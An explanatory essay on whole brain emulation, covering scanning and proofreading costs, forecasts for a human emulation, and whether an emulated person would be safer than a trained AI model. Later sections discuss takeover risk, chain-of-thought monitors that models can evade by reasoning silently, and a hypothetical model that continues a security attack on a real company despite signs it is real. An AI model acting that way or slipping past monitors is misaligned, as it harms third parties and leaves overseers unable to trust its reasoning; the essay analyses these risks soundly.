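These figures cover a scan of shapes alone. An emulation may also need molecular labels, for example to identify silent synapses or predict dendritic spikes. Electron microscopy can label very few proteins at a time. In expanded tissue, technicians attach fluorescent antibodies to a few proteins, image them, wash the antibodies off and start again with others. If each round covers c markers, then m markers take

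m / c rounds, rounded up,

and every round means staining and imaging the whole brain again. With four markers per round, 20 markers would take five rounds and turn 16,000 microscope-years into 80,000. The data grow with the number of markers too. Streaming a human scan over a year takes about 600 terabits per second in greyscale, and about 18 petabits per second with 30 colours. Researchers have imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse tissue, lining up the rounds to within 25 to 39 nanometres. If an emulation needed hundreds of markers, which Schons considers possible, this approach would become impractical for a whole brain.

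One way to save work is to have software predict a marker, which then needs no staining round of its own. The LICONN team trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue, and it was accurate on images that weren't used in training. Measuring a marker that can be predicted this way adds little information, so the markers most worth measuring are the ones that shape doesn't reveal. Another way to save work is to leave out of the scan any detail that hardly varies within a cell type.

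### Tracing the neurons

After imaging, software has to follow each neuron through the stack of images, and even very rare mistakes ruin the result. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images at 20 nanometres each. If the software loses the thread once in 100,000 images, the chance of following that axon to the end is

(1 − 10⁻⁵)^50,000 ≈ 61%,

and many axons are much longer than a millimetre. People therefore check the tracing by hand. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. When the Wellcome Trust costed a mouse connectome in 2023, it put the imaging at $200 million to $300 million and the proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion.

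Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, reduces this cost. It generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, and a second neural network, which processes a larger stretch of tissue, scores how plausible each resulting shape is. On high-quality images, this made proofreading 84 times faster, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders earn. A human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion. PATHFINDER may therefore be good enough for a mouse brain, but for a human brain the software would have to do almost all the checking itself.

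Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, but later in the same essay gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions for the first one. Recent connectomes of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. The whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron to bring a human connectome down to $1 billion.

Protein barcodes could make tracing errors less serious. The nonprofit E11 Bio uses viruses to give neurons random combinations of 18 proteins, which allows about 262,000 (2¹⁸) different codes. Technicians read each code by staining the expanded tissue in several rounds. If the software loses track of an axon at a damaged section, it can search for the same code on the other side, even hundreds of micrometres away. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

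Codes don't have to be unique to be useful. With 25 proteins, a human brain would have thousands of neurons for every code, but Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons would have the same code as a neuron they share a synapse with. Delivering the codes is harder, because one of the better viruses that can be injected into the blood reaches 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person hoping to be emulated would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and barcodes can't help with brains that are already preserved.

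### Costs by level of detail

The table shows what each level of detail requires to scan and run, alongside the biology from earlier sections. The computing figures are for emulating a human brain in real time, and those based on event-driven synapses use a rate of one spike per second.

| Level of detail | Extra data to collect | Computing needed | Done for any whole brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, fixed synapses | Connectome, and whether each synapse excites or inhibits | Up to about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second if event-driven; about 20,000 GPUs, mainly for memory | Fly, tested mainly on a few reflexes |
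| Five compartments, short-term synaptic change | Dendrite shapes, ion channels, transmitter release | 3 × 10¹⁷ if event-driven, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ if not; about 34,000 H100s for memory | No; partial models of the worm |
| Hundreds of compartments | Ion channels along each branch | About 3 × 10¹⁹ for 500 compartments | No; mouse cortex only, with passive dendrites |
| Shared neuromodulator and astrocyte variables | Receptors on each cell type | Little extra | No |
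| Lasting plasticity | Update rules, and molecular labels at synapses | Perhaps 1.5 to 3 times the arithmetic and twice the memory | No |
| Proteins and other chemicals in every compartment | Their concentrations throughout the brain | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | No |
| Single molecules | Every molecule's position | 10⁴³ | No |

Simulating neuromodulators and lasting plasticity takes fairly little computing power, but the data for them may be among the hardest to get. A computing budget is therefore a poor guide to what the whole project would cost.

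It also matters when builders find out which rows they need, because slicing or expanding a brain destroys it. They can add computers later, but if they scan someone's brain without a marker that turns out to be essential, they can't go back and measure the missing molecules. Some of this risk is avoidable, because certain kinds of electron microscopy keep the sections, which lets technicians stain and image parts of them again, and builders can store a preserved brain while the methods improve. It is safer to scan several mouse brains first with more markers than seem necessary, and to drop a marker from the human scan only if models of the mice do just as well without it.

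## When could a human emulation exist?

Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to well into the next century. Forecasters disagree partly because they have different kinds of emulation in mind. None of them assumes that AI systems will take over most of the research, which could bring emulation forward by decades.

### From flies to humans by the late 2040s

Schons gives the most specific forecast. With about $100 million in funding, a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could exist within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten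 years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. That puts the human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s.

An Allen Institute article from May 2026 also gave timelines of three to eight years for emulating the fly and zebrafish brains, and "a few decades" for a human brain. This isn't independent support, because the article is about the report led by Schons and co-written by Arkhipov, who works at the institute.

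Schons's schedule depends on software soon doing almost all of the proofreading. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the price has halved roughly every five years. At that rate, it would not reach 35 cents per neuron, or $30 billion for a human brain, until the late 2060s. The price has to fall much faster to meet Schons's date, most likely through automatic proofreading.

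The mouse date also leaves little room for delay. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) reports that mapping the male fly's nervous system took a decade. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to map the whole brain by 2033. If the map then took the five years that Schons thinks possible, it would be ready around 2038. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect the map to take another 10 to 15 years.

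Recordings of living brains are even further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. The best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second. By Schons's figures, recording every neuron would take about 700 times as many measurements per second in a mouse and about 860,000 times as many in a human. Schons expects whole-brain recordings of mammals to remain infeasible for now, so builders would have to infer each neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, an approach Schons describes as speculative and underexplored.

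The late 2040s is also a date for a generic human emulation, built from many people's data. The 2026 LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets it as a date for a frozen emulation as well. Schons wants emulations to have plasticity, but the forecast includes no separate time or money for working out the update rules.

### A survey of neuroscientists

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 were found through the abstract booklets of a computational neuroscience conference. Response rates were low, at 12% for the first group and 7% for the second. The invitation mentioned memory but not emulation, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part.

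Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neurons' connections and the strengths of synapses, rather than of "molecular or subcellular details". Fewer (45.6%) agreed that sufficiently advanced science could recover even one specific memory, such as a password, from a static snapshot of a whole brain's structure and molecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

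The researchers then asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions and estimate the probability that someone could, in theory, build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if the builders had recordings only from other animals of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal. On an easier question, whether the preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%. Those answers clustered around 10% and 75%, however, and few respondents gave one near the median.

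Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. These are the medians:

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. They are also hard to reconcile with the earlier answers. At least half of those who answered were 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, yet at least half gave no more than a 62% chance that a preserved brain and recordings of the same animal would be enough. Some may have been thinking of other methods or not have thought much about the dates.

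The survey defined an emulation as a copy of a particular brain that behaves indistinguishably from the original. This is stricter than Schons's standard of a generic emulation, but it only partly explains why the two dates for a human emulation are more than 75 years apart. The neuroscientists were also much more pessimistic about small animals. They expected a worm emulation in 2045, while Schons expects a fly or fish by about 2034. If no small animal has a convincing emulation by the mid-2030s, Schons's dates for later emulations will have to be pushed back too.

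### Sandberg's forecast from 2014

An older forecast falls between these two. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, emulation arrives at

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

the year when the last of three requirements is met: affordable computing, a scanner that can capture a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg drew the necessary level of detail at random, centred on ion channels and currents, and set a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious work on scanning would start at some point in the following 30 years and take about a decade. The time needed for the neuroscience varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

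In Sandberg's model, the median date for a human emulation was 2064. Half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures exclude the 20% of simulated futures in which computers never became powerful enough. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses.

It's too early to judge the dates, but the model seems to have been wrong about what would cause the delay. Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the model's futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. By the previous section's estimates, renting the chips for a five-compartment emulation would already cost several hundred million dollars a year, which is within Sandberg's budget. But nobody is close to scanning a human brain or knowing how to turn the scan into a person. Sandberg also set no budget limit for scanning, which now looks like one of the largest costs.

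An earlier version of the model, which used different data on computer prices, gave a median date of 2059, with neuroscience as the most common cause of delay. The choice of data affected the bottleneck much more than the date. The blog post *Computing Cost Floor Soon* disputed Sandberg's assumption that the price of computing would soon stop falling. This disagreement matters less if an emulation needs only a few compartments per neuron, but it would still matter if an emulation had to track proteins.

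If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, human emulation may arrive with little warning. Sandberg pointed out that a breakthrough could come after years of apparent stagnation, when computers were already cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation. Neuroscientists' past predictions give little reason to expect better forecasts now. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reviews a book of predictions from 2014 and concludes that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology.

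### How the date depends on detail

If point neurons and a wiring diagram are enough, the timeline depends mainly on scanning and tracing. Most of the remaining work would be industrial, such as building thousands of microscopes and making the tracing software reliable. The late 2040s is then a reasonable early date, and more money could bring it forward. The resulting emulation might be frozen and behave plausibly for only a few minutes.

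Adding compartments and neuromodulators makes the missing measurements the main problem. On a fixed budget, with prices halving every five years, the five rounds of scanning needed for 20 molecular markers would cause a delay of

5.2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 12 years,

which moves the late 2040s to about 2060. A hundred markers would take 25 rounds and add about 24 years. A project with five or 25 times the money could avoid most of this delay. Money wouldn't help as directly with the missing recordings. The date depends on whether researchers can learn to predict a neuron's activity from its shape and molecules, and experiments on fish and mice in the 2030s could show whether that works.

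If an emulation has to include molecular update rules, the date probably depends mainly on how long it takes to find them. Few people work on this, and there is no trend in cost or speed to extrapolate. Testing a rule for slow changes also takes a long time. Without much more capable AI, this kind of emulation seems more likely in the 2070s or later than in the 2040s. Continuing a person's life for years would also require this kind of emulation.

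### Advanced AI will probably come first

AI that could do much of this research may arrive before any of these dates. The evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. But laboratory research is harder to check than software, so the trend doesn't show that AI could run an emulation project by then.

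Forecasts of when AI will outdo human experts vary widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median answers, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of prediction.

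The LessWrong essay predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It claims essentially no overlap with the dates for emulation. This claim is slightly too strong, because the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for AGI match Schons's date for emulation, the late 2040s. But Schons's date is optimistic and could slip by decades, so emulation would come first only if AI progress slowed sharply while emulation research went unusually well.

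One good reason to expect this order is that developers can test a new AI system in hours or days, while emulation researchers have to wait for tissue and animals. AI also receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with perhaps tens of millions for emulation. Partial success in understanding the brain might also help AI developers before anyone finishes an emulation, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues.

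### The delay after advanced AI

Suppose that AI surpassed human researchers tomorrow. It could trace neurons without human help, choose more informative experiments and find faster ways to simulate the molecules in a synapse. Schons doubts that such gains would carry through dozens of steps that depend on one another, many of them limited by chemistry. The LessWrong essay estimates the time that would remain:

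- 3 to 12 months to find and confirm the update rules, because lab-grown neurons are slow to mature
- 2 to 4 months to scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's
- 2 to 4 months to prepare and scan a human brain and reconstruct its wiring

These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. The essay rounds the lower figure to six months, which it calls very optimistic, and says the work could easily take more than a year. Scanning a human brain in three months would require about 64,000 of the fast microscopes that nobody has built yet, at a cost of $11 billion to $16 billion. Five rounds of staining would need five times as many microscopes.

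The estimate for growing neurons looks too long. Laboratories could start new batches every week, before anyone knew which experiments to run on them. Researchers would then wait only once for neurons to mature, or not at all if they had started the first batch early enough before the AI was ready. A point-neuron emulation with fixed synapses could skip the search for update rules, which would leave four to eight months.

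The estimate for testing looks too short if the emulation has to last. By the essay's figures, a human emulation could run at most about five times faster than a person, so finding out how it behaves after ten years would take at least two years. Mice live for only two or three years, so they can't show whether a slightly wrong rule would cause trouble over decades. The essay acknowledges that long-term behaviour is especially hard to check and that a careful team might want to test monkeys first. A team in a hurry could skip the long tests, but it would then be trusting an emulation whose long-term behaviour nobody had observed.

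Could an advanced AI find a much better way to scan a brain? The essay doubts it. MRI of a living brain resolves about 100 micrometres, thousands of times too coarse, and optical methods see only about a millimetre deep. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but at current speeds a human brain would take millions of years. The essay also suggests that getting so much information out of a living brain would require an extraordinary data rate. Its own figures don't support this. The wiring and synapses come to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, and reading them over a year would take

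1.7 × 10¹⁶ / (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 5 × 10⁸ bits per second,

about the speed of a good home internet connection. The real difficulty is getting a sensor close enough to each of 170 trillion synapses without damaging the brain. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) identifies tiny probes that could collect data inside a living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors in whether emulation arrives by 2063. No such probes exist, but known physics doesn't seem to rule them out, and the essay's author admits to not having looked hard for alternatives.

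A faster scan would save only two to four months on the human step and perhaps some weeks on the mouse. Probes that left the brain intact could save more by letting researchers watch the same synapses change over days, which would help them find the update rules. With known methods, a delay of six months to two years seems reasonable, or longer if researchers first have to test the emulation over years of simulated life. This estimate also assumes that whoever controls the AI is willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on an emulation.

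### A halt to AI, or much more money

If governments halted AI development after AI had become able to run an emulation project, the halt would need to last only a year or two for emulation to catch up. The LessWrong essay uses a simple model to estimate how much earlier work would help. Suppose that the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and that an emulation takes T months to build with the earlier work and T + Δ months without it. The work makes a difference only if the halt lasts past T but collapses before T + Δ, which has probability

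e^(−hT) · (1 − e^(−hΔ)) ≈ hΔ · e^(−hT).

This probability is highest when h = 1/T. By the essay's estimate, an extra $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months. With Δ = 0.3 months and T = 12 months, the probability is at most about 0.9%.

Funding is much more likely to make the difference if the halt begins before AI can do most of the research. People would then have to build the emulation at something like Schons's pace, with today's AI tools for tracing and coding, so money could save years. If the halt began later, an advanced AI would quickly redo most of what people had achieved. Suppose heavy funding cut the work from 25 years to 20. If the halt were expected to last about 20 years, the same formula gives about an 8% chance that the funding would make the difference. But governments would have to keep the halt going for decades.

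Without a halt, extra funding would help most if advanced AI is still far away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. The LessWrong essay estimates that a billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times the field's annual funding, but predicts that the money would achieve almost nothing if AGI arrives within five years, because hiring people and building laboratories takes too long. Even a well-supported project can spend that long gathering data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists plan to collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain, and that questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility.

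If brain emulation were funded on the same scale as AI, a point-neuron emulation could exist much sooner, because the money would pay for microscopes and tracing. Funding would speed up work on update rules less, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. The first $100 million would probably be best spent studying the small animals in Schons's plan, to find out what later scans need to measure.

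## Would an emulated person be a safer advanced AI than a trained model?

Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous would rather build it by emulating a person than by training a model. They may never have that choice, because trained AI will probably come before emulation. The choice could still arise if governments halted AI development for decades, or if developers had an AI that they only partly trusted but that could build an emulation for them. The comparison below is between a trained model and an accurate emulation, which would have the original person's memories and motives and keep learning as that person would.

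### The case for copying a person

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals people want it to. Developers have to train those goals into a model and then find out whether the training worked, whereas an emulation of a kind and honest person would be kind and honest from the start. Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that a good enough emulation could keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality, though cruder and distorted copies would probably come first. Even some opponents of emulation research, who worry about its by-products, think a true emulation would be mostly aligned.

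In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers this argument and two others. One is that people know how to judge other people and bargain with them. The other is that progress might be slower and easier to foresee, because an emulation would at first be no smarter than the original, only faster and easier to copy. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom doubts all three. Human nature may be a poor template for a powerful mind. People have no experience judging modified emulations, and designers could make a synthetic AI easy to understand. It also isn't clear that emulations would improve more slowly than other kinds of AI.

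*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that an emulation would be worth choosing if it were safer than the other routes to general AI, even if it weren't perfectly safe. It also reports that a workshop rated emulation as both the least feasible and potentially the most useful neuroscience-based approach to AI safety.

The speed of progress would depend partly on how much computing power exists when the first emulation runs. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Today's computers would have that effect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects the world to have AI chips equivalent to about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, those chips could run only 5,000 emulated people. If emulation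 arrives decades from now, there may be enough computing power to run millions of copies within weeks of the first success, leaving society little time to adjust.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many people's scans could then be ready when the last scientific problem is solved, so the first emulations would be more numerous and varied. That would make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

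### Power without the usual limits

Human motives include ambition, resentment and loyalty to one's own group. Most people never have a chance to take power over everyone else, so a lifetime of decent behaviour is limited evidence of what they would do if they had one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by misaligned AI. Even an accurate emulation of the wrong person could bring about something very like a human takeover.

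People who misuse power also face limits that an emulation might escape. Dictators need soldiers and officials who will obey them, and they grow old and die. An emulation could fill those posts with copies of itself and might never age. It could also modify its own mind, perhaps starting with something harmless, such as dulling its boredom, and later altering what it cares about. Nobody has lived under these conditions, so our experience of judging people is a weaker guide to how an emulation would behave than it first appears.

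Copying makes an emulation easier to manipulate too. A salesman or blackmailer usually gets only a few attempts before the target becomes wary. Someone with a saved copy of an emulation can try one approach, restore the copy and try another, and the copy never learns that it has been through this before. If each approach has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works in 5,000 attempts is

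1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

An attack that worked on one copy of an emulation would probably work on every other copy in a similar state. Attackers can exploit trained models in the same way, so an emulation would have no special protection from this kind of attack, which people mostly don't face.

### Theft, and selection for obedience

An attacker would first need a copy of the emulation. RAND concluded that protecting the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers that store what they have learned) may require far more investment than developers seem likely to make. An emulation's saved state would need similar protection. By the earlier estimate, it would be about 2.7 petabytes. Sending that much data over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 25 days, so a careful operator might notice. But it would fit on about 90 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which an insider could steal.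 Running the copy at human speed would still take tens of thousands of chips, so the most likely thieves are governments and large companies, at least at first.

Eckersley and Sandberg think the safety of emulation depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can keep control of their computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, thieves could use it to run stolen emulations, and emulation would be more likely to destabilise international politics. Whether developers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Openness makes emulation safer if computers are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they are not. They tentatively favour openness.

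The legitimate owners of an emulation may be a bigger problem than thieves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how they could use copying to increase output. They could save an emulation when it is rested and concentrating well, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. They could also give thousands of copies different training or small software changes, keep the best performer as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. An emulation that objected to deletion would be less useful, so owners would prefer ones that didn't mind. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

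Market competition would push in the same direction. As long as an emulation earns more than its computing costs, someone can profit by running another copy, so wages fall until they only just pay for the computing. A small advantage then matters a great deal. For example, suppose obedient copies start as 1% of all emulations and their numbers grow 5% a month faster than everyone else's. After t months, the ratio of obedient copies to the rest is

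(1/99) · 1.05^t,

which passes 1 after 94 months. Obedient copies would be the majority in under eight years, even if nobody had set out to replace the others.

The economist Robin Hanson, who calls emulations "ems", describes a similar economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people, and many would exist only long enough to do one job. He is more cheerful about this than Shulman and expects most ems to find their lives worth living. In the post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as an additional argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

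If these pressures are real, the safety of the first emulation is weak evidence about the safety of those that exist ten years later. The first might be a volunteer chosen for good character, while its successors might have been selected over many rounds for output. Regulation could prevent this within one country, but Shulman thinks a country that allowed superorganisms might grow fast enough to dominate the others. It might also be more willing to fight, since a war that killed 90% of its members would do it little harm if it could soon replace them with copies.

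Shulman also describes how the same techniques could make the world safer. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty with inspection teams made up of emulations from both sides. The inspectors would send only short, public messages, and any of them could warn the world of a violation. Their operators would regularly reset them to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't carry home secrets or gradually change their loyalties. But a government could staff a police force in the same way and make a dictatorship permanent. Because the method would work equally well for either purpose, its effect on safety depends heavily on who controls the first emulations.

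### How trained models compare

A large language model learns a lot about human values from text. It can explain why a promise matters and predict which actions people will find cruel. The LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites this as a reason to doubt that emulations would add much. But a system can know what people value without being motivated by it, as a good con artist does. The strongest argument for emulation is that it would copy a person's motives along with their knowledge.

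Motives matter most when instructions don't fit the situation. Suppose developers ask a model to break into a simulated company as a security test, but a configuration error has connected the model to the internet and the company it finds is real. A model trained mainly to complete its tasks might ignore the signs that the company is real and continue the attack.

A conscientious security expert who suspected that the target was a real company would probably stop to check. An emulation of that expert might too, at least the first time. But it would live in a simulated world, and if its operators had put it through hundreds of tests disguised as real events, it could easily come to treat a real company as another test. Part of the danger comes from the model's situation rather than its motives, and emulations would often be in the same situation.

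An emulated brain would also not necessarily be easier to interpret than a trained network. Developers could record every spike in an emulation, just as they can record every number in a network, but they would still have to work out what the activity meant. Researchers have put far more effort into interpreting and testing language models than emulations. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning.

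That advantage is limited, because a model can also work things out without writing them down, and what it does write may not match how it reached its answer. But an emulated person would think silently, so monitors wouldn't have even this imperfect evidence.

Training on human text also doesn't limit a model to a human level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on almost everything people have written, which gives the models broader knowledge than any individual has. An emulation would start with one person's knowledge and skills, which makes its early abilities easier to predict. But the same paper argues that a system that imitates people could exceed human abilities simply by replicating itself, and an emulation could do that too.

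The biggest practical difference is that a trained model is easier to correct. Developers can retrain a faulty model, test it on thousands of new problems and compare it with earlier versions, but they have no accepted way to retrain a jealous or power-hungry person. They could start again with another volunteer or restore an earlier copy, though the copy would have the same character. If builders had to choose one system and could never correct it, an emulation of a well-chosen person would be a safer choice than a model trained with today's methods. That advantage matters less the more they can correct their mistakes.

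### One transition or two

Even a trustworthy emulation might be only a temporary stage. Emulated researchers could go on to build a synthetic AI more capable than themselves, and the world would then go through two dangerous transitions. Let d be the risk of catastrophe from going directly to advanced synthetic AI, e the risk from the arrival of emulations, and s the risk when emulated people later build synthetic AI. Emulation first is safer only if

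1 − (1 − e)(1 − s) < d.

If d is 20% and e is 5%, s has to be below 15.8%, so emulations must make the second transition about a fifth less risky than going directly. If d were only 6%, s would have to be below about 1%. The argument for emulation first is much stronger for people who are pessimistic about building synthetic AI directly, as Bostrom also concludes. These percentages are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones.

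Bostrom gives several reasons why the second transition, from emulation to AI, might be safer. Emulated people would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. If they had become cleverer than ordinary humans, they would also be better at controlling it. The group that led in emulation might also keep its lead, and so could develop AI without racing anyone.

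In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon estimates how much thinking time a lead over competitors would provide. The United States got the atomic bomb about four years before the next country. A project with a four-year lead, whose emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety. At five times human speed, roughly the limit estimated earlier, it would have only 20. That would still be useful, but a small team of emulations would be competing with a much larger number of ordinary researchers.

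Salamon's argument also conflicts with the hope that emulation would bring gradual change, so supporters can't count both advantages in full. Emulations running on slow, scarce computers would give society time to adapt but would give their builders little extra time to think. With fast emulations, the builders would have more time to think, but society would have less time to adapt.

Salamon thinks emulation would probably improve the odds, but that a world with emulations would not be stable because emulated researchers could design synthetic AI faster than human researchers could. The time between the arrival of emulations and the arrival of synthetic AI might therefore be short. A halt on AI development would have to cover emulated researchers too, or building emulations could end the halt.

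All these arguments assume that emulations come first. But *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, predicts that emulations will come in the distant future, after AGI, or both, if they are ever created. If they come after AGI, they could not help with the first transition, only with a later one to AI systems far more capable than those that already existed.

Salamon mentions that a partly controlled AI could build the emulations, which people could then use to develop better AI. But people who don't trust the AI also have reason to distrust an emulation it built. The AI could change the emulated person's loyalties in ways that a short conversation wouldn't reveal. People would need their own way to compare the emulation with the original brain before relying on the emulation for anything important.

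### Many copies of trusted people

The most common proposal is to choose a few trusted people and run many copies of them during a dangerous period, to do work such as supervising AI systems or safety research. The LessWrong essay argues that this would come too late and cost too much. It estimates that an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a skilled professional's. With 1% of the world's AI chips, operators could run about 50 emulations at the end of 2027. The scan would also kill the volunteer, at least temporarily, and biological humans with AI tools could do the same supervisory work.

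The best reply is that trust matters more than cheap labour in some jobs. If nobody could find a trained model fit to guard the world's most dangerous AI, 50 well-tested emulated guards might be worth billions of dollars a year. A government could test an emulation's loyalty by running the same temptation on a thousand copies, which it can't do with a human guard, and then start every shift from the state that had passed. Shulman's treaty inspectors, for example, could inspect secret sites without taking the secrets away, because their saved states would be restored afterwards.

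Copies of one person would share that person's weaknesses, however. Suppose that each of five different people has an independent 5% chance of abusing a position of trust, and that it takes three of them to do serious damage. The chance that at least three turn is

10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

If the five are copies of one person in the same situation, they will tend to turn together, and the chance of all five turning could be close to 5%. A safe group would therefore need copies of several different people, each of whom would have to volunteer and be scanned. Ordinary people already differ from one another, so emulated guards make sense only where being able to test and reset them is essential.

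### Enhancing one person into a superintelligence

A more ambitious plan is to emulate a good person and gradually make the emulation more intelligent, in the hope that its values survive. The LessWrong essay argues that this probably wouldn't compete with synthetic AI, which would already be more capable and easier to improve. Everyone would have to hold off on improving synthetic AI while the emulation caught up. The essay also notes that small chemical changes to the brain can alter personality, and that making someone much more intelligent is a far bigger change. Researchers would find its effects harder to interpret than the effects of changing a system they had designed themselves.

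Supporters can reply that the changes could be small and reversible. After each one, unmodified copies of the original person could question the new version and reject it if its values seemed different. Ordinary AI development has no such judge, because a model's earlier versions may share its faults. But even good checks would leave some risk at every step. If each step had a 99% chance of preserving the values that matter, the chance of preserving them through 100 steps would be

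0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

The original person would also become less able to judge the new versions as those versions grew more intelligent. If the builders tried many changes and kept those that scored best on intelligence tests, they could select for changed values without noticing. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part has unexpected effects elsewhere.

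A better reply might be to leave the emulated brain unmodified, which would avoid the most dangerous step. A large group of such emulations with good software could still achieve far more than the original person. But running many copies brings back the cost of computing and the danger of shared weaknesses. The group might also fall well short of what synthetic AI could do, so the plan still depends on a lasting agreement to restrain synthetic AI.

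### One person as a reference for human values

The least demanding proposal is to treat an emulation as a working example of human values and consult it when designing other AI systems. One emulation might be enough, so cost matters less. The LessWrong essay objects that an emulation would still come too late for the most important decisions. Researchers can already interview and study living people without killing them, and language models have learned a lot about moral reasoning. One person can't represent everyone, and scanning a representative group would need many more volunteers.

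An emulation would allow experiments that are impossible with living people, though. A researcher could ask it a moral question, erase its memory of the conversation, and ask again with the arguments in a different order. Repeating this hundreds of times would show which answers depended on how the question was presented. Copies could also spend years considering a hard question separately, and researchers could check whether they reached the same conclusion. If the copies ran at five times human speed, ten years of thought would take two years.

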